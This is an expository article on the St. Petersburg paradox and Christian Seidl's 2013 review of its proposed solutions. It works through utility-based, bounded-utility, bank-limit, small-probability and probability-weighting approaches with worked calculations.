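# Christian Seidl's "The St. Petersburg Paradox at 300" and its verdicts on the proposed solutions

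## The game, its infinite expected value and Seidl's review

The St. Petersburg paradox is a problem in decision theory, the study of how a rational person chooses between options with uncertain results. It concerns a simple gambling game that has infinite value under the usual method of valuing gambles, yet hardly anyone would pay more than a modest sum to play it. Mathematicians have known of the problem since 1713, and their attempts to solve it led to much of the modern theory of choice under risk. In *The St. Petersburg Paradox at 300*, the economist Christian Seidl (2013) examined the proposed solutions with one mathematical test.

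### The game and its expected value

The player tosses a fair coin until heads first appears. If that happens on toss n, the player wins 2^n dollars, so the possible prizes are $2, $4, $8, $16 and so on without limit.

| Toss on which heads first appears | Probability | Prize | Probability × prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | $2 | $1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | $4 | $1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | $8 | $1 |
| 4 | 1/16 | $16 | $1 |
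| 10 | 1/1,024 | $1,024 | $1 |
| 20 | 1/1,048,576 | $1,048,576 | $1 |
| n | 1/2^n | $2^n | $1 |

The expected value of a gamble is the sum of each prize multiplied by its probability. A single toss that pays $10 on heads and nothing on tails has an expected value of $5. Someone who plays it many times will win about $5 a round on average, so $5 looks like a fair price. In the St. Petersburg game, every extra toss halves the probability and doubles the prize, so every product in the last column is $1. The number of tosses has no limit, so the expected value is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. A truncated game that stops after 20 tosses, and pays nothing if all 20 land tails, has an expected value of $20, and one that stops after a thousand tosses has an expected value of $1,000.

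Although the game's expected value is infinite, half of all players win $2, and three in four win at most $4. Someone who pays $1,000 to play comes out ahead only if the first nine tosses all land tails, which has a 1 in 512 chance of happening.

If a rational person always takes the option with the highest expected value, they should pay any finite fee for one round of a game that will almost certainly return a few dollars. That seems absurd, so the game looks like a counterexample to the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in *The St. Petersburg Paradox* that this is not a paradox in the strict logical sense, because nobody has derived a contradiction.

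Every prize in the game is finite and only the expected value is infinite, so objecting that infinite prizes are impossible does not help. An odd consequence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the philosopher James Joyce, is that the game is worth more than any of its possible prizes. By the same rule, a player who has just won a billion dollars should give it all back for another round. Adding a premise turns the puzzle into an inconsistency. These three claims cannot all be true: it is rational to pay more than every finite amount for the game, the buyer knows the winnings will be finite, and it is never rational knowingly to pay more for a thing than one will receive.

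### From a die to a coin

The problem was first posed with a die, in a letter that the Swiss mathematician Nicolas Bernoulli sent from Basel on 9 September 1713 to Pierre Rémond de Montmort, a French writer on games of chance. The letter opens Richard Pulskamp's translation, *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013). It contained two related problems. In both, one person throws a die until a six comes up, and the other pays a number of coins that depends on the number of throws. In the first problem the payments rise by one coin a throw, as in 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. In the second they follow a faster progression, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 or 1, 3, 9, 27, or else the squares or the cubes. Bernoulli wrote that most of this was not difficult, but that Montmort would find "something most curious".

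Montmort answered that there was no difficulty and that one only had to sum the series. He did not sum them, so in February 1714 Nicolas Bernoulli found the values himself with a shortcut. The first game has some expected value x. The player has a 1/6 chance of throwing a six on the first throw and getting 1 coin. The player has a 5/6 chance of missing and facing the same game again with every prize one coin higher, which is worth x + 1. So x = (1 + 5(x + 1))/6, which gives x = 6. The same reasoning applies to the doubling prizes 1, 2, 4, 8, except that after a miss every prize is twice as large and the remaining game is worth 2x. So x = (1 + 10x)/6, which gives x = −1/4.

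A game that can only pay out cannot have a negative value. The algebra fails because it assumes that x is finite, and no finite value works here. Bernoulli partly recognized this and suggested that the negative fraction meant "more than infinity". He concluded that the rule of expected value was at fault and proposed counting very small probabilities as zero. Montmort accepted the answer of 6 but could not believe the infinite one. He promised a proper answer, but in December 1716 he excused himself as absent-minded and lazy, and he died in 1719.

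Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician from Geneva, replaced the die with a coin "to render the case more simple" in a letter he sent Nicolas Bernoulli from London on 21 May 1728. His game pays 1 coin if heads first appears on the first toss, 2 on the second, 4 on the third and so on. In this eighteenth-century version, the prizes are 2^(n−1) instead of 2^n, so each term of the expected value is 1/2 instead of 1, but the sum is infinite either way. Yet Cramer observed that no person of good sense would give 20 coins to play. He explained that sensible people value money by the use they can make of it.

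Nicolas passed the problem to his cousin Daniel Bernoulli, then at the Academy of Sciences in St. Petersburg, who independently reached a similar idea. Daniel Bernoulli's *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* appeared in Latin in the Academy's journal in 1738 (the English translation dates from 1954), and the paradox is named after that journal. The paper is slightly wrong to present the coin game as the last of the problems that Nicolas had sent to Montmort. The coin was Cramer's idea, according to the letters and to the economist Tibor Neugebauer in *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*.

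The other paper that matters for Seidl came two centuries later, from the Viennese mathematician Karl Menger. In a note to the English version, *The role of uncertainty in economics* (1979), Menger recalled that he had essentially finished the paper by 1923 and had presented it to the Viennese Economic Society in 1927. It appeared only in 1934. According to *Ethics and economics in Karl Menger*, the editor of the *Zeitschrift für Nationalökonomie* had refused it because it used too many formulas, and it had to wait until the economist Oskar Morgenstern took over the journal. Menger argued against Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli that larger prizes can bring the paradox back. According to *The mean, the median, and the St. Petersburg paradox*, his discussion also got the mathematician John von Neumann interested in utility, and so influenced the book on game theory that von Neumann and Morgenstern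 published in 1944.

### Utility and the certainty equivalent

The solutions of Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli rely on two more ideas. Bernoulli introduced the first with a story about a very poor man who finds a lottery ticket that will pay either nothing or 20,000 ducats, with equal probability. Its expected value is 10,000 ducats. Bernoulli thought the man would not be foolish to sell it for 9,000 ducats, and that a rich man would be foolish to refuse to buy it at that price. If both judgments are right, the worth of a gamble depends on how useful the money is to the person who receives it, as well as on the prizes and probabilities.

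A utility function assigns each prize a number for how much it is worth to the player. Expected utility is calculated in the same way as expected value, with the utility of each prize in place of the prize. If utility is proportional to money, the game's expected utility is still infinite. If each further ducat adds less utility than the one before, large prizes count for less than their face value. A utility function is bounded if it never exceeds some fixed number, however large the prize.

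Expected utility is not measured in ducats, so to get a price one must convert it into the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the player values as much as the gamble. Suppose, for example, that the utility of a prize is its square root. The ticket's winning prize then has a utility of about 141, and the expected utility is half of that, about 71. Squaring the unrounded figure gives a certainty equivalent of 5,000 ducats, so an owner with this utility function would gladly sell at 9,000. Cramer insisted on this conversion in 1728 and called the resulting sum the "equivalent".

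The St. Petersburg game has no certainty equivalent for a player whose utility is proportional to money, since no sure finite sum is as good as the game. A solution based on utility must give the game a certainty equivalent, preferably one close to what people would pay to play.

### The ratio test

Whether a game has a finite value is a question about an infinite series. The first convenient tool for such questions came from Jean le Rond d'Alembert's *Réflexions sur les suites divergentes ou convergentes, §I* in 1768, when the paradox was already more than half a century old. Neugebauer dates the earliest use of the name "Petersburg problem" to the same year, also in d'Alembert.

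The ratio test applies to a series of positive terms and uses the limit of the ratio of each term to the one before it. The series converges, meaning that its sum is finite, if this limit is below 1, and diverges to infinity if the limit is above 1. This is because terms that are each at most, say, nine tenths of the previous one shrink fast enough to keep their total below a fixed bound, whereas terms that keep growing by a fixed proportion cannot have a finite total.

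Take the die with doubling prizes. The first six comes on throw n with probability 5^(n−1)/6^n, because n − 1 misses must precede it, and the prize is 2^(n−1) coins. The terms of the expected value are therefore

1/6, 10/36, 100/216, …

Each term in the series for the expected value is 5/3 of the one before, because the probability is multiplied by 5/6 while the prize doubles. Since 5/3 is greater than 1, the sum diverges and the expected value is infinite, as Nicolas Bernoulli suspected.

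The test also works for the other progressions in his letter. Tripling the prizes gives a ratio of 5/2, so the expected value of that game is infinite too. With squares or cubes, the prizes grow by an ever smaller proportion from one throw to the next, so the ratio tends to 5/6 and the expected values are finite, at 66 coins for the squares and 1,086 for the cubes. Montmort's breezy reply mentioned the squares and cubes, and he was right that for those one only had to sum the series. He did not mention the two progressions that produce the curious result, an infinite expected value.

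The ratio test is inconclusive for the coin game. Every term of the St. Petersburg series equals 1 (or 1/2 in the eighteenth-century version), so the ratio of successive terms is exactly 1, and a ratio of 1 is compatible with either a finite or an infinite sum. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics, in *D'Alembert criterion (convergence of series)*, gives the example of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, whose ratio tends to 1 and whose sum is infinite. The ratio for 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … also tends to 1, but its sum is finite, about 1.64. A more elementary argument shows that the coin game's series diverges. A series can have a finite sum only if its terms shrink towards zero, and these terms are constant.

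When Cramer replaced the die with a coin, he simplified the game and unintentionally put it exactly on the border between games with finite and infinite expected values. A slight change makes the expected value finite. If the prizes grow by a factor of 1.99 per toss instead of 2, the ratio is 0.995 and the expected value is $199, although the tenth prize falls only from $1,024 to $974. If the prizes stay at 2^n but the coin lands heads 51 times in 100, the ratio is 0.98 and the expected value is $51.

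### What Seidl set out to do

This sensitivity is the subject of Seidl's two papers. In the 2013 article, Seidl recounts the paradox's origin and the solutions people have proposed, and uses the ratio test to treat all the versions and proposals uniformly. A companion working paper, *The Petersburg Paradox: Menger revisited* (2012), also combines history with analysis. There he names the main attempted solutions after their most fervent proponents: Bernoulli and Cramer, the French naturalist Buffon, and Menger. He also sets out to correct several misconceptions in the literature.

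The companion paper divides the game into three mappings, or rules that turn one thing into another. The first assigns a prize to each number of tosses; in the St. Petersburg game, it turns n into 2^n. The second is the utility function, which assigns a number to each prize. The third transforms those utilities into other utilities. It adds no new games, since a transformed utility function is still a function of the prizes, but it separates the question of what a prize is worth to somebody from the question of what happens to the series when a theorist stretches or compresses that worth.

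The probabilities are separate from the three mappings. Each term of the series is a probability multiplied by the final utility, so the ratio of successive terms, which d'Alembert's test examines, is the ratio of successive probabilities times the ratio of successive utilities. With a fair coin, the ratio of probabilities is always 1/2. The expected utility is therefore finite if the ratio of utilities tends to a limit below 2, and infinite if the limit is above 2. If the limit is exactly 2, as in the original game, the test is inconclusive and a separate argument is needed.

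Seidl speaks of "regaining" the paradox, which means changing the winnings, the utilities or the probabilities so that a game with a finite expected value has an infinite one again. For example, if the coin lands heads 51 times in 100 and the prizes are 2^n, the game is worth $51. If the prizes instead grow by a factor of 2.1 per toss, the ratio between successive terms of the expected value rises to 1.029 and the value is infinite. Biasing the coin further could make it finite again, and this process could be repeated indefinitely.

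Seidl describes as novel this last feature of his analysis, that suitable transformations of either the winnings and utilities or the probabilities can solve or regain the paradox. Nicolas Bernoulli had already solved it through the probabilities in 1714, when he proposed counting small ones as zero, and Menger had already regained it through the prizes. Seidl's contribution is therefore presumably the symmetry between the two methods. Changing the probabilities can undo the effect of changing the winnings or their utilities, and changing the winnings can in turn undo the effect of changing the probabilities.

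## Changing the utility of the winnings

### Bernoulli's logarithm and Cramer's square root

Daniel Bernoulli and Cramer kept the coin and the prizes and changed only what the prizes are worth to the player. Both used the eighteenth-century prizes of 2^(n−1) coins. The simplest case is a player whose only wealth is the winnings.

Bernoulli assumed that the utility of a small gain is inversely proportional to a person's wealth. In Neugebauer's illustration, ten more cents mean about as much to the owner of 1,000 ducats as one more cent means to the owner of 100. This assumption makes utility a logarithmic function of wealth. Every doubling of a sum adds the same amount of utility (0.693 with the natural logarithm), so the prizes 1, 2, 4 and 8 have utilities of 0, 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079. The utilities rise in equal steps while the probabilities keep halving, so the ratio of successive terms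 in the expected utility tends to 1/2 and the series converges. The player gets 0.693 units of utility for each tail before the first head, and there is on average one such tail, so the expected utility is 0.693. This equals the utility of 2 coins, so the certainty equivalent is 2 coins.

A player with savings values the game more highly. Bernoulli puts its value at about 3 ducats for someone who owns 10, about 4 for someone who owns 100 and about 6 for someone who owns 1,000. From there, each doubling of the fortune adds only about half a ducat. The value reaches 20 ducats at a fortune of nearly 300 billion, and Cramer thought no sensible person would pay 20 ducats to play.

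Cramer took the square root of the winnings as their utility, reasoning that 40 million coins might give twice the pleasure of 10 million. The utilities of the prizes are then 1, 1.414, 2, 2.828 and so on. The first term of the expected utility is 1/2 and each later term is 0.707 times the one before, so the sum is 0.5/(1 − 0.7071), or 1.707. Squaring this gives a certainty equivalent of about 2.9 coins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mistakenly reports Cramer's 2.9 as the expected utility, while Neugebauer correctly reports it as the price.

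In the same letter, Cramer made a blunter proposal, which was to cap utility. He wrote that the huge sums due after a hundred or a thousand tosses would give him no more pleasure than 10 or 20 million coins. He set the limit at 2^24 coins, about 16.8 million, and let utility be proportional to money below it. The first 24 outcomes then contribute 1/2 each, or 12 in all. Every later outcome counts as 2^24 coins, and together these outcomes have a probability of 1/2^24, so they contribute 1 more, making the game worth 13 coins.

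| Utility of a prize of x coins | Limit of the ratio | Expected utility | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | infinite | none |
| logarithm of x | 0.5 | 0.693 | 2 coins |
| square root of x | 0.707 | 1.707 | 2.9 coins |
| x up to 2^24, constant above | 0.5 | 13 | 13 coins |

With the modern prizes of 2^n, the three finite prices become 4, 5.8 and 25. The cap does the least to explain why people offer so little. In the eighteenth-century game, halving the cap lowers the value by only half a coin, so Cramer would have had to claim that winnings above 16 coins would give him no extra pleasure to bring the value down to 3.

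Nicolas Bernoulli told his cousin in 1732 that the theory was "most ingenious" but did not solve the problem. He wanted a price that was fair to both players, whereas a utility function measures what the game is worth to one of them, which depends on that player's wealth. Two centuries later, Menger accepted that the player's own valuation is what matters but objected to the mathematics.

### Menger's larger prizes

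The logarithm works because it turns prizes that double into utilities that rise by equal steps. Menger saw that one can choose prizes whose logarithms still double. If the game pays e^(2^n) coins, where e is about 2.718, the utility of the prize is 2^n. Its probability is 1/2^n, so every term of the expected utility is 1 and the sum is infinite, as in the original game with money.

Each of these prizes is the square of the one before, so they grow very fast: about 7, 55, 2,981, 8.9 million and 79 trillion coins. If the prizes instead grew by a fixed factor, as in 1, 10, 100 and so on, a player with logarithmic utility would still put a finite price on the game, equal to that factor (here 10 coins). For Cramer's square root, much slower growth is enough. Prizes of 4, 16, 64 and so on have square roots of 2, 4, 8 and so on, which make the expected utility infinite.

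### Why only a bound is enough

The same trick works against every unbounded utility function, however slowly it rises. If utility is unbounded, then for every n there is a prize with a utility of at least 2^n. If the game pays that prize when heads first appears on toss n, each term of the expected utility is at least 2^n × 1/2^n = 1, and the sum of infinitely many such terms is infinite.

Now suppose that utility never exceeds some number M. Each term is at most M/2^n, so the expected utility is at most

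M × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = M.

The prizes make no difference, nor do the probabilities, since they always add up to 1. Muller and Marwala (2019), in *Relative Net Utility and the Saint Petersburg Paradox*, state the result as Menger's theorem: a game has a finite price for every possible sequence of prizes if and only if the utility function is bounded. They also cite a stronger theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, which requires utility to have a lower bound as well as an upper one. Without a lower bound, a game of ever greater losses could be infinitely bad.

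Seidl concludes in the companion paper that only bounded utility functions avoid the paradox. This is true of the whole family of games that one can make by changing the prizes, and a paper about regaining the paradox should be read as making that claim. It would be false of the original coin game alone, since Bernoulli's logarithmic utility function is unbounded but gives that game a value of 2 coins.

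Seidl then calls the various solutions disguised attempts to supply the missing behavioral justification for a bound. The theorem does lack one, since its proof establishes that a bound is necessary if no game is to have infinite value, but not why anyone's appreciation of money should have a limit. Cramer openly offered a reason when he wrote that he could get no more pleasure from 2^100 coins than from 20 million. Bernoulli is harder to fit into Seidl's description, because the idea that a ducat matters less to the rich is a reason for utility to rise more slowly, and it can do that forever without reaching a limit.

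A bound on utility also doesn't guarantee a reasonable price. Suppose Cramer's player, who values any prize above 2^24 coins as if it were 2^24 coins, is offered Menger's prizes of e^(2^n). The expected utility is now finite, but the player would still pay about 1.6 million coins for a game that returns less than 3,000 coins seven times in eight. Anyone troubled by the original paradox because the price is absurd, and not because it is infinite, has grounds to be troubled by this too.

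### Peters and the price of the ticket

The physicist Ole Peters (2011) argued that Menger's case against unbounded utility rests on mistakes, one of which concerns the prizes. Menger's own version paid W × e^(2^n) − W, where W is the player's fortune, and Menger thought it obvious that "no normal person would risk his total fortune" on it. But the smallest prize is about 6.4 times the fortune, so a person who hands over everything is certain to end up more than six times as rich, and a normal person should be delighted to play. Prizes of e^(2^n) coins, which do not depend on W, avoid this mistake.

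Peters regards the other mistake as more serious. Menger calculated the expected utility of playing for free, found that it was infinite, and concluded that the player would accept any price. But paying a price P also reduces utility. With logarithmic utility, the loss is ln W − ln(W − P), which grows without limit as P approaches the player's whole fortune W. Bernoulli's rule compared the expected gain from the prizes with this loss. On Peters's reading, a player who follows the rule never pays W or more, so the acceptable price is finite and logarithmic utility passes Menger's test.

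With prizes of e^(2^n), a player who follows Bernoulli's rule accepts any price below their wealth W, because the expected gain is infinite and the loss is finite. Someone who owns 1,000 ducats would pay 999 of them. Half the time this player would get back about 7 ducats, and three times in four would finish with less than 56. Someone who owns a million would pay 999,999 and get the money back one time in eight. The price is finite only because the player's wealth is finite. Peters has hardly removed the original complaint, which was that people who follow the theory would give up all they have for a game that usually pays a few coins.

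Menger's point can also be stated without a ticket price. Suppose the player finds a ticket, like the poor man in Bernoulli's story, and somebody offers to buy it. With logarithmic utility and prizes of e^(2^n), keeping the ticket has infinite expected utility, while any sum of money has finite utility, so no offer is high enough. The game therefore has no certainty equivalent, and Peters's argument about the cost of buying does not change that.

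Peters's larger aim was to do without utility. In *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox*, Peters (2010) objected that an expected value is an average over outcomes that cannot all happen to the same person. He argued that what matters to an individual is how wealth grows over successive gambles. In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) give the example of a gamble that raises a player's wealth by 50% on heads and lowers it by 40% on tails. The expected value rises by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so over a long run of tosses the player loses about 5% a round. The average rises because a few extremely lucky players win enormous amounts, while nearly everyone else loses almost everything.

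Because the gains and losses multiply, the long-run growth rate is the average of the logarithm of the factor by which wealth changes in a round. For the St. Petersburg game this is

Σ (1/2^n) × ln[(W − P + prize)/W],

and the player should buy if the sum is positive. The formula is the same as the expected change in logarithmic utility, but the logarithm now comes from compounding and involves no assumption about how much anyone enjoys money. In the original game it gives nearly the same prices as Bernoulli's rule, about 6 ducats for someone who owns 1,000.

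With prizes of e^(2^n), the growth rate is infinite at any price that cannot bankrupt the player. The worst prize is about 7.4 coins, so someone with 1,000 and access to credit should pay anything up to about 1,007, which is even riskier than Bernoulli's rule. Peters acknowledges that the player has an even chance of ending up with practically nothing, and that the advice makes sense only if the player can repeat equivalent games as often as they like, so that later wins make up for the losses. For a game that comes once in a lifetime, he concedes that mathematics cannot offer much help. Peters and Gell-Mann reply that the idea of an isolated gamble is ill-conceived, because a person who loses a house cannot bet it again. That is a fair point about ordinary investments, but it is less relevant to the St. Petersburg game, in which the question is what to pay for a single round.

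### What a bound costs

If utility stops rising once a prize reaches a certain size, as in Cramer's proposal, the player is indifferent between all larger prizes. Neugebauer doubts that anyone is this indifferent. People who say they have no use for a second 16 million would still choose to have it, if only to leave it to their children.

A smoother utility function, such as x/(x + 1,000,000) for x coins, avoids strict indifference. More coins are always better, but utility never reaches 1. However, a billion coins already have a utility of 0.999, so a player with this function would take a certain billion over a 99.9% chance of a trillion. Some people would probably endorse that choice, because one person can do little with a trillion coins that they couldn't do with a billion.

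The case is harder if the prizes are not money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions days spent in Heaven, and cites the game theorist Robert Aumann for the point that a prize might be a religious or aesthetic experience. The philosophers Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, use years of happy life. Suppose that 10^10 such years would bring a person extremely close to the upper limit of utility, and compare two gambles on a fair coin:

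| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10^10 years of happy life | 1 hour of misery |
| B | 10^80 years of happy life | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

If the limit is close enough, the extra years in B add less utility than the extra second of misery takes away, so the person must choose A. Beckstead and Thomas call this implausibly extreme risk aversion. Nothing in the example is improbable, so one cannot explain discomfort with this choice by saying that people reason badly about tiny chances.

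Some decision theorists would answer that utility must be bounded, whatever the examples suggest, because this follows from the axioms of expected utility theory. The continuity axiom says that if a person likes B at least as well as A, and C at least as well as B, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to that person as B for certain. Let A be $1, B be $2 and C be something of infinite utility. Any chance of C, however small, makes the lottery better than $2, and no chance of C leaves only $1, so no lottery matches B. A person who satisfies the axiom therefore cannot assign infinite utility to anything. But if utility is unbounded, a St. Petersburg game with infinite utility can always be constructed, so the axiom requires a bound.

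The argument works only if the continuity axiom applies to games with infinitely many possible prizes. Unbounded utility is compatible with continuity as long as every lottery has finitely many outcomes, each of finite utility. Someone who thinks the St. Petersburg game is better than any finite prize will therefore deny that the axiom applies to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a possible view. It also gives the rejoinder that talk of utility is meaningless without continuity, because the axioms define utility as a measurable quantity. It notes, however, that some theorists have built theories of utility that do not rely on the axiom. Citing continuity to prove that utility is bounded, without an independent reason to apply it to this game, comes close to assuming the conclusion.

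### Unbounded value and the choice of causes

The same dispute affects decisions about which causes to support. In *In defense of fanaticism*, Wilkinson (2020) imagines a donor with $2,000 who can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund speculative physics with a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful future lives possible. Wilkinson defines fanaticism as the view that, for any sure good and any probability above zero, some finite good is so large that a chance of it at that probability is better than the sure good. A donor who maximizes expected utility can avoid fanaticism only if utility is bounded. According to an online *Summary* of Wilkinson's paper, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count objections to fanaticism among the strongest objections to strong longtermism, which gives priority to the far future.

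Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because the alternatives seem worse. If the total value of the world has an upper limit, the importance of helping people now depends on how close the world already is to that limit, which in turn depends on what happened in ancient Egypt or in remote galaxies. Wilkinson also distrusts the intuition against long shots, citing evidence that jurors are as likely to convict when a fingerprint match has a 1 in 100 chance of error as when it has a 1 in a million chance.

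Beckstead and Thomas argue that both positions have unwelcome consequences. They show that a fanatic (they say "reckless") faces a version of the St. Petersburg paradox even without calculating expected utilities. For a fanatic, given any good x₀, there is a larger good x₁ such that a 1/2 chance of x₁ is better than x₀ for certain. There is then an x₂ such that a 1/4 chance of x₂ is better than x₁ for certain, and so on. Suppose a gamble gives x₁ with probability 1/2, x₂ with probability 1/4 and in general xₙ with probability 1/2^n. This gamble is at least as good as the 1/2^n chance of xₙ alone, which is better than xₙ₋₁ for certain. The gamble is therefore better than every one of its own possible outcomes.

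## Limiting the bank and discounting small probabilities

Bounding utility means assuming a limit to how much people can want. Other solutions avoid an infinite price without this assumption, on the grounds that nobody could pay the game's largest prizes or that those prizes are too improbable to matter.

### A bank that can run out

A bank that holds $2^35, about $34 billion, can pay the full prize of $2^n only if the first heads comes by toss 35. If it pays nothing when heads comes later, the game is truncated at 35 tosses and has an expected value of $35. Doubling the bank adds one more possible prize, which raises the expected value by only $1. If the $34 billion bank instead pays out everything it has when heads comes after toss 35, the expected value is $36.

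Smaller units of payment hardly help. Neugebauer reports that the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand proposed staking grains of sand or atoms of hydrogen, which are less scarce than coins. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so a bank that owned all of them could offer a game worth about 265 atoms.

Buffon raised the objection in the eighteenth century, and Neugebauer lists the game theorist Lloyd Shapley among those who repeated it in the twentieth. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey wrote that anyone who offers the game is a liar, because no bank is indefinitely large.

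The economist D. L. Brito appealed to time instead of money. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the argument, the player might die before the tossing ends. That makes the expected value finite but still unreasonably large. Someone who tosses once a second for 50 years can make about 1.6 billion tosses, and a game limited to that many is worth about $1.6 billion. A single random draw can also replace the tosses. For example, a dart thrown at a line lands in the first half with probability 1/2, in the next quarter with probability 1/4, and so on.

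Neugebauer describes Brito's argument differently, as an argument that utility is bounded because time is scarce. The idea is presumably that a person can enjoy only so much in one life. The economists Tyler Cowen and Jack High replied with a game that adds a minute of life for every tail. This seems a weak reply, because each tail doubles the money but adds only one minute. A player who wins $69 billion on toss 36 gets 35 extra minutes to spend it.

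A better reply to Jeffrey is that the bank does not need unlimited money in its vault, because the player always wins a finite sum. The bank only has to raise that sum afterwards, and a central bank could print it. Jeffrey answered that printing so much money would cause inflation and make the largest prizes less desirable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds that the prizes could be adjusted for inflation. This cannot work indefinitely with money, however, because no number of dollars can buy more than everything for sale.

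But the prizes need not be money. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an Experience Machine that can produce any experience, which could supply pleasures worth 2^n units of utility. With such prizes the paradox remains a problem for the theory, though few people have firm intuitions about what to pay for such a game.

The other reply is that the player need not be certain the bank will keep its promise. Hájek and Smithson, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, point out that any credence (degree of belief, measured as a probability) above zero in that promise, multiplied by an infinite value, is still infinite. The problem also affects other decisions, because any option with some chance of leading to the game has infinite expected utility.

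Jeffrey's solution restricts what the player can believe when unsure how rich the bank is. Each term of the expected value is $1 multiplied by the player's credence that the bank can pay that prize, so the value of the game is the sum of those credences. If the player is sure of the first 35 prizes and halves the credence for each further one, the sum is 35 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, or $36. If the credence never falls below one in a trillion, the sum is infinite. To keep the sum finite, the player must give no credence to an unlimited bank, and the credences for ever larger finite banks must shrink fast enough. These requirements are reasonable for a bank that pays in dollars, but harder to defend for prizes such as days in Heaven, where nobody knows what the limit would be.

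### Counting small probabilities as zero

Nicolas Bernoulli's proposal to ignore small probabilities drew on an idea of his uncle James Bernoulli, a founder of probability theory. James called an event morally certain if its probability is so close to 1 that nobody can perceive the difference, and morally impossible if its probability is correspondingly close to 0. He wanted magistrates to set the threshold for moral certainty, perhaps at 99/100 or 999/1,000, so that judges would not favor one side.

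Nicolas applied this to Cramer's remark that no sensible person would give 20 coins for the game. He supposed that such a person regards every prize above 20 coins as impossible. With the eighteenth-century prizes of 2^(n−1) coins, only 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 remain. Each contributes half a coin, so the game is worth 2.5 coins. The first prize he dropped was 32 coins, which has a probability of 1/64. Nicolas admitted that the limit was imprecise, since nobody could justify ignoring a probability of 1/100 but not one of 1/99. It is also unclear why someone who refuses to pay 20 coins must believe that they cannot win more than 20.

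Buffon based his threshold on everyday life. Mortality tables put a 56-year-old man's chance of dying within the next day at about 1 in 10,000, and Buffon thought a healthy man of that age would disregard it. He concluded that people may treat any probability of 1/10,000 or less as zero. For money he preferred a higher threshold of about 1/1,000, because he thought the fear of death was stronger than any feeling about winnings. Neugebauer collects several rival proposals, which give the following values for the eighteenth-century game.

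| Proposed by | Probabilities treated as zero | Tosses that count | Value in coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicolas Bernoulli | 1/64 or less | 5 | 2.5 |
| d'Alembert | 1/128 or less | 6 | 3 |
| Buffon, for money | below 1/1,024 | 10 | 5 |
| Buffon, in general | 1/10,000 or less | 13 | 6.5 |
| Daniel Bernoulli | 1/100,000 or less | 16 | 8 |
| Émile Borel, "human scale" | below 1/1,000,000 | 19 | 9.5 |

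The thresholds differ by a factor of more than 15,000, but the highest price is less than four times the lowest, because halving the threshold adds only half a coin to the price. The choice of threshold is arbitrary, but it does not matter much for this game.

Buffon's threshold matters more in other gambles. A player who ignores probabilities below 1 in 10,000, as Buffon proposed, prefers a 1 in 9,999 chance of one coin to a 1 in 10,001 chance of any fortune, however large. Beckstead and Thomas call theories "timid" if they permit passing up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Buffon's evidence is also weak. Men of 56 ignore a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying each day, but this doesn't show that they are right to, and the risk adds up to more than 3% a year.

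Discounting small probabilities causes a different problem when outcomes are finely divided. A pack of 52 cards has about 8 × 10^67 possible orders, so the probability of each is far below any threshold in the table, yet every shuffle produces one of them. If we describe each outcome of the St. Petersburg game by both the toss and the order of a shuffled pack, even heads on the first toss splits into outcomes with negligible probabilities. Grouping all outcomes that pay the same prize solves this case, but it fails for a lottery with a million tickets that all pay slightly different sums.

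The philosopher Nicholas Smith defends a more flexible principle. He holds that every lottery has some probability threshold below which a rational person need not consider outcomes, but that the threshold can differ from one lottery to another. For the pack of cards, it can be lower than the probability of any single order. Smith also rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. He argues that decision theory already requires people to ignore outcomes of probability zero, and that nobody can be obliged to apply such a rule with infinite precision.

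This answers the card example but weakens the solution. The principle lets a player choose a threshold of 1/2^1000 for the St. Petersburg game, which makes the version with prizes of $2^n worth about $1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Smith permits people to ignore small probabilities but doesn't require them to. A player who takes all of them into account and pays a fortune to play is still rational by this principle.

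The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs argued that Smith's principle, together with a consistency condition that Smith also accepts, sometimes leads a person to take arbitrarily much risk for arbitrarily little reward. Suppose someone ignores risks below 1/10,000 and is repeatedly offered one coin for accepting a 1 in 20,000 chance of death. They ignore the risk and accept every time. Over 20,000 such offers, their chance of dying is about 63%. Smith could choose a lower threshold for the series as a whole and reject it, but each offer would still look acceptable on its own.

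Pruss (2023), a philosopher, found a related problem in which a small chance of a terrible deal counts as a good deal. Anyone should refuse a deal with a 1/100 chance of losing a million coins and a 99/100 chance of winning 100. But suppose the player has only a 1/1,000 chance of getting this deal, and otherwise nothing happens. The chance of the loss is then 1/100,000, which falls below Buffon's general threshold and is ignored, while the chance of the win is nearly 1/1,000, which counts. Under this rule, the player should accept. Pruss suggests that some of these problems might disappear if the weight given to a probability fell gradually towards zero instead of dropping there at once.

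### Weighting every probability

Probability weighting replaces probabilities with decision weights that may be larger or smaller than them. The philosopher Lara Buchak discusses a rule that squares probabilities, so that small ones lose most of their influence. In the game with prizes of $2^n, squaring turns the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 into weights of 1/4, 1/16 and 1/64. Multiplying each weight by its prize and adding the results gives 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, so the game is worth $1.

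This is too low, because the player is certain to win at least $2. The squared probabilities add up to only 1/3. Buchak's full theory avoids this by squaring the probability of winning at least a given prize and using the differences between successive squares as the weights. These weights are 3/4, 3/16, 3/64 and so on. They add up to 1 and give the game a value of $3.

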